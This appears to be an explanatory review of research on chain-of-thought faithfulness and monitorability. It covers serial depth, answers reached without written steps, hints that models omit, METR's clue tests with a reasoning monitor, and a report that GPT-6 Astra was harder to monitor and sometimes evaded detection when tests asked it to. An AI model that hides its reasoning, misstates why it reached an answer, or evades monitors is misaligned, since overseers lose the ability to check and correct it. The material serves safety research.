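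The accuracy a model gains from chain-of-thought prompting gives a rough idea of how often it needs its steps. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, writing out steps raised a small Qwen model's score on GSM8K by 68 points. The model therefore needed the steps to solve at least 68 of every 100 problems, or about three-quarters of those it got right. It gained nothing on the science questions of ARC-C, so its reasoning there could have had no effect on its answers.

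### How much work fits into one pass

The theorems on transformers show that a model with a fixed number of layers can do only limited serial work per token, but they don't give the limit for any particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to calculate it. The method breaks a model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers. The depth is the length of the longest sequence of operations between one readable token and the next in which each operation depends on the one before. For example, adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a computer can add them in pairs and then add the two sums.

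The result is an upper bound, since the same computation might be arranged with less depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion, so it grows much more slowly than model size.

A change of design could increase it far more. Some proposed models reason in a latent form, feeding their internal state back in as the next input instead of a word. Others, called looped transformers, run the same layers several times before producing a token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers per token and a text of $S$ tokens:

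$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17)$$

Suppose that a model has 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens. The bracket is then 48 + 17 + 17 = 82, which gives the following depths:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard, 60 layers | 4,920 |
| The same layers run twice for each token | 9,840 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning before any text | 4,920,000 |

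According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have instead increased serial computation by letting models write more.

These figures are useful for comparing designs, but they don't show which problems need written steps. One unit of depth is a single operation such as an addition, and nobody knows how many operations a step of reasoning takes. The measure also doesn't account for whether the text makes sense. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model learned their meaning from ordinary text in pretraining, even if later training has made the model's reasoning hard to follow. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate depth before they train a model.

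### What models solve without written steps

The limit can also rise without any change of design if a model learns to do more in each pass. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models on 1,000 problems of each of two kinds. One kind had five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and the other was the product of two four-digit numbers. They turned reasoning off and gave ten solved problems with only the answers, so this was direct few-shot answering. In a second version, they put filler, the numbers from 1 to 100, before each answer. The table shows seven of the models:

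| Model | Arithmetic (%) | Arithmetic with filler (%) | Multiplication (%) | Multiplication with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
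| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

GPT-5.5 solved almost all the problems without visible steps. GSM8K problems take a similar number of steps, so a model like this may no longer need to write out its working for many of them, although it must also interpret the story in a word problem. This is consistent with the theorems, because a single pass can in principle multiply, and seven nested operations are few compared with the layers of a large model.

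The asterisks mark models whose providers don't let users begin the reply. For the others, the researchers began the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for reasoning steps. They warn that selection effects may have influenced the marked results and that they can't control how providers run the models. The jump from 23.2% for GPT-5.2 to 99.8% for GPT-5.5 may be real progress, but GPT-5.5 might also have done some reasoning the researchers couldn't see.

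The 30-point gain that Opus 4.6 made with filler is particularly doubtful because, judging by its margin of error, the 91.7% comes from only about 80 replies. Opus 4.5's gains of 10 to 11 points are better supported. In 2022, by contrast, a row of dots before the answer did not help LaMDA. Recent models can apparently use the extra positions, although Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains are small compared with those from written steps.

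It is less clear what the filler does. On multiplication with no worked examples, Qwen3-235B still benefited from filler when the researchers blocked the filler positions from reading the question, so the filler can't have been doing work specific to the problem in that setting. Of the 17 kinds of filler the team tried on multiplication, those that hurt Qwen3-235B most without worked examples helped it most when it had five or ten.

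Training can also teach a model to reason without writing out its steps. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Deng, Choi and Shieber gradually removed the written steps during fine-tuning, and the resulting model solved over half of the GSM8K problems with no visible reasoning. They also cite evidence that frontier models can combine several facts without writing them down, which supports one of the explanations for the lack of a gain on MuSiQue.

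A model may also settle on its answer early in a chain of thought. According to Baherwani and colleagues, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activations much earlier than a monitor could detect it in the written steps. The remaining steps might have checked the answer, but they can't have been needed to find it.

### Hints that models don't mention

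One way to test faithfulness is to change something in the prompt that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning steps mention it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by arranging the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always A. This pattern influenced the models' answers to the test question, but their explanations did not mention it.

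A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes experiments of this kind as a test of a simple picture in which the question leads to the steps and the steps lead to the answer. The results rule that picture out. They also fit the argument from difficulty, because picking up a preference for A takes hardly any serial work and a model can do it without writing about it. A user could expose the bias by shuffling the options in the examples and asking again, but not by reading the steps.

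Later studies put a hint beside the question instead. Anthropic's researchers used this method in their reports on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which measured how often reasoning models mention the hints they use. In one version, the prompt includes the supposed answer in a block of data about the question. In another, the prompt says that a Stanford professor recommends an option. If the model gives the hinted answer to a question it otherwise gets wrong, the researchers assume that it used the hint and check whether its reasoning steps mention it. The steps often left the hint out.

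This test can overstate the problem. On a question with four options, a model that switches to a different option at random will choose the hinted one a third of the time, and it won't mention the hint because the hint didn't influence its answer. Anthropic's later research tried to correct for guessing, but METR, which repeated the test, doubts that the correction works in every case.

How often models mention a hint also depends on the kind of hint and on the model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared three reasoning models with ordinary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on MMLU questions and found that the reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of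 the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is probably because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives it something to resolve, whereas a helpful hint agrees with it. A rate measured with one kind of hint is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from giving a false account. A short text can't include everything that influenced a model, so some omission is unavoidable. They report that, in some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and that models mention hints far more often when given more computation.

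If the extra computation means more sampled replies, part of this increase comes simply from having more chances to see a mention. A model that mentions a hint in 10% of its replies will mention it at least once in 16 independent replies about 81% of the time. This helps a researcher who can sample many replies but does little for a user who reads only one.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard yes-or-no questions with a plain instruction to think step by step before answering. One sign of unfaithfulness is when a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter, but argues differently each time. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful.

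### Hints that take work to understand

The three Anthropic hints that METR repeated were easy enough for a model to use in a single pass, so the argument from difficulty gives no reason to expect a model to write about them. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested the argument by making the hints harder. The team wrote 131 clues of varying complexity. In one, a record of a change to a computer program gives the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

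The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The model had failed each one ten times out of ten, so a correct answer was almost certainly due to the clue. For each clue, METR also estimated how likely the model was to work out its meaning with no written steps, and counted the clue as requiring chain of thought if that probability was 1% or less.

In 21,272 runs with complex clues, METR found only three in which the steps plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the work of deciphering it. This test uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A strict definition requires the model to admit using the clue, and by that standard the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR illustrates the difference with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In an invented reply, the model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and gives 23. METR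 counts this reply as faithful under the relaxed definition because it shows the necessary calculation, but unfaithful under the strict one because it lies about where the calculation came from.

As the dream example shows, the argument from difficulty covers the calculation but not the reason for doing it. A model that needs the text to multiply and add has to write something that carries the numbers forward. It doesn't need to write down why it is doing the sum, so that part can be missing or false.

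METR then tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. The reader was OpenAI's o3, which saw the problem and the model's reply, including its reasoning, but not the clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue, and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs in which the model had solved the problem itself. It did almost as well on clues simple enough for a model to use in a single pass, even though the models often didn't mention these clues. At least on this task, then, monitoring can work well even when the reasoning leaves out the clue, presumably because the steps of a model that solves a hard problem look different from those of a model that already has the answer.

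A clearance rate of 96.2% still means many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model uses a forbidden clue in one of every 1,000 runs. In 100,000 runs, the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 cases and wrongly flag about 3,800 other runs, so only about one flag in 39 would be right. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if a developer can easily have the model try again.

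The models normally ignored the clues in METR's tests, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues. It also kept only clues that the model could decipher at least 95% of the time with written steps. The result applies to reasoning that a model must do in text and can do well, which is only part of what a reader might want to detect.

### Changing the steps

Other tests keep the question the same and change the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to a model's steps or paraphrased them, then checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the steps in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

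The measure behind this last result counts how often a model's answer differs with and without chain-of-thought prompting. By this measure, faithfulness rose up to a size of 13 billion parameters and then fell, but the fall may reflect higher accuracy rather than less faithful reasoning. A model that gets 90% of questions right directly and 95% right with steps can change its answer on at most 15% of them, however closely it follows its steps. High accuracy therefore limits a model's score. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) tested whether the pattern appears in other model families, and its title gives the same interpretation. A larger model needs its steps on fewer questions, so on an easy test they will seem to have less effect on its answers.

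A measure called early answering has the same weakness. It gives a model its own steps one at a time and asks for the answer after each. If the model can state that 5! is 120 only after reading the multiplication step, that step probably mattered. If it answers 120 at once, the measure scores the chain as unfaithful, even though the model may have done what the steps describe.

### Worked examples and faithfulness

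Few studies directly compare the faithfulness of zero-shot and few-shot reasoning. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) came closest in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which tested whether worked examples can make reasoning more faithful. They had models answer training questions with chain of thought, scored each chain by early answering, and used the highest-scoring chains as examples. In some versions, they drew ten chains for each question and kept the best. The examples improved faithfulness only marginally, and the gains did not carry over from one dataset to another. Fine-tuning on faithful chains did no better, and editing the models' internal activations achieved even less.

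This isn't surprising, because faithfulness depends on how the text was produced as well as on what it says. Two models could write the same solution word for word, one by calculating as it wrote and the other by justifying an answer it already had, and an example in a prompt includes only the words. Choosing examples by the early answering test also favours questions that the model can't answer until late in the chain, so the chosen examples may differ from the rest mainly in difficulty.

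In the prompting experiments, examples often changed the form of a model's reasoning more than its substance. Distilled R1 models, for instance, copied the length of the textbook solutions in their prompts. A neat solution in the style of the examples is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, and it may leave the reader with less of the model's own reasoning to check.

Examples can also influence a model in ways that its visible reasoning shows. When solved cases led GPT-5.2 to interpolate instead of using a formula, its working showed the change of method. The preference for A in Turpin and colleagues' experiment did not appear in the reasoning, probably because interpolation, unlike choosing A, requires calculation.

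Leaving out the examples removes this hidden influence, but it doesn't make the reasoning faithful. The contradictory yes-or-no answers came from prompts with an instruction but no examples. Llama 3.1 8B, given only the problem about the orange and pineapple drinks, worked out the correct answer in its visible reasoning but still gave the wrong answer it had started with.

How a model was trained may affect the reliability of its visible reasoning more than whether the prompt is zero-shot or few-shot. Korbak and colleagues trust the steps of ordinary models less than those of reasoning models because training rewards ordinary models for text that looks helpful and harmless, including the steps. Developers usually reward reasoning models for the final answer and do not grade the steps directly, so training puts less pressure on the steps to look good. An additional experiment by Chua and Evans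 supports this explanation. It suggests that reward models, which score replies during training, make a model's account of itself less faithful.

### Monitorability as models change

Korbak and colleagues recommend reading chains of thought as one safety measure among several, and warn that the ability to do so is fragile. If developers greatly increase reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, models' reasoning could drift away from ordinary language. Rewarding short or inoffensive steps could teach a model to write acceptable steps that do not match its decisions. Models designed for latent reasoning might not need text at all. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to test monitorability, publish the results, and consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

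*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that are easy to apply. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the steps, and coverage is whether the steps include the reasoning behind the answer. A capable language model scores both by following a prompt. Readers can use these scores to detect reasoning that has become garbled or incomplete, but a fluent and complete argument could still score well even if the model reached its answer some other way.

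In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. It sometimes avoided detection in tests that asked it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical report as describing a "substantial decrease", with lower scores at most output lengths. OpenAI still calls monitorable reasoning a core goal of its research, but concludes that it also needs ways to check models that don't depend on their written steps.

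The company also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. A model can become both better behaved and harder to monitor. But if the system that raises the flags relies on the chain of thought, a model that writes less incriminating text would get fewer flags even if its behaviour had not changed. The two findings are therefore hard to interpret separately.

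Nobody outside OpenAI has established why monitorability fell. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra is a looped transformer, and several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues reply that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They think greater depth may have contributed to the fall, though this is not established, and ask developers to report each new model's depth and the results of direct tests of its monitorability.
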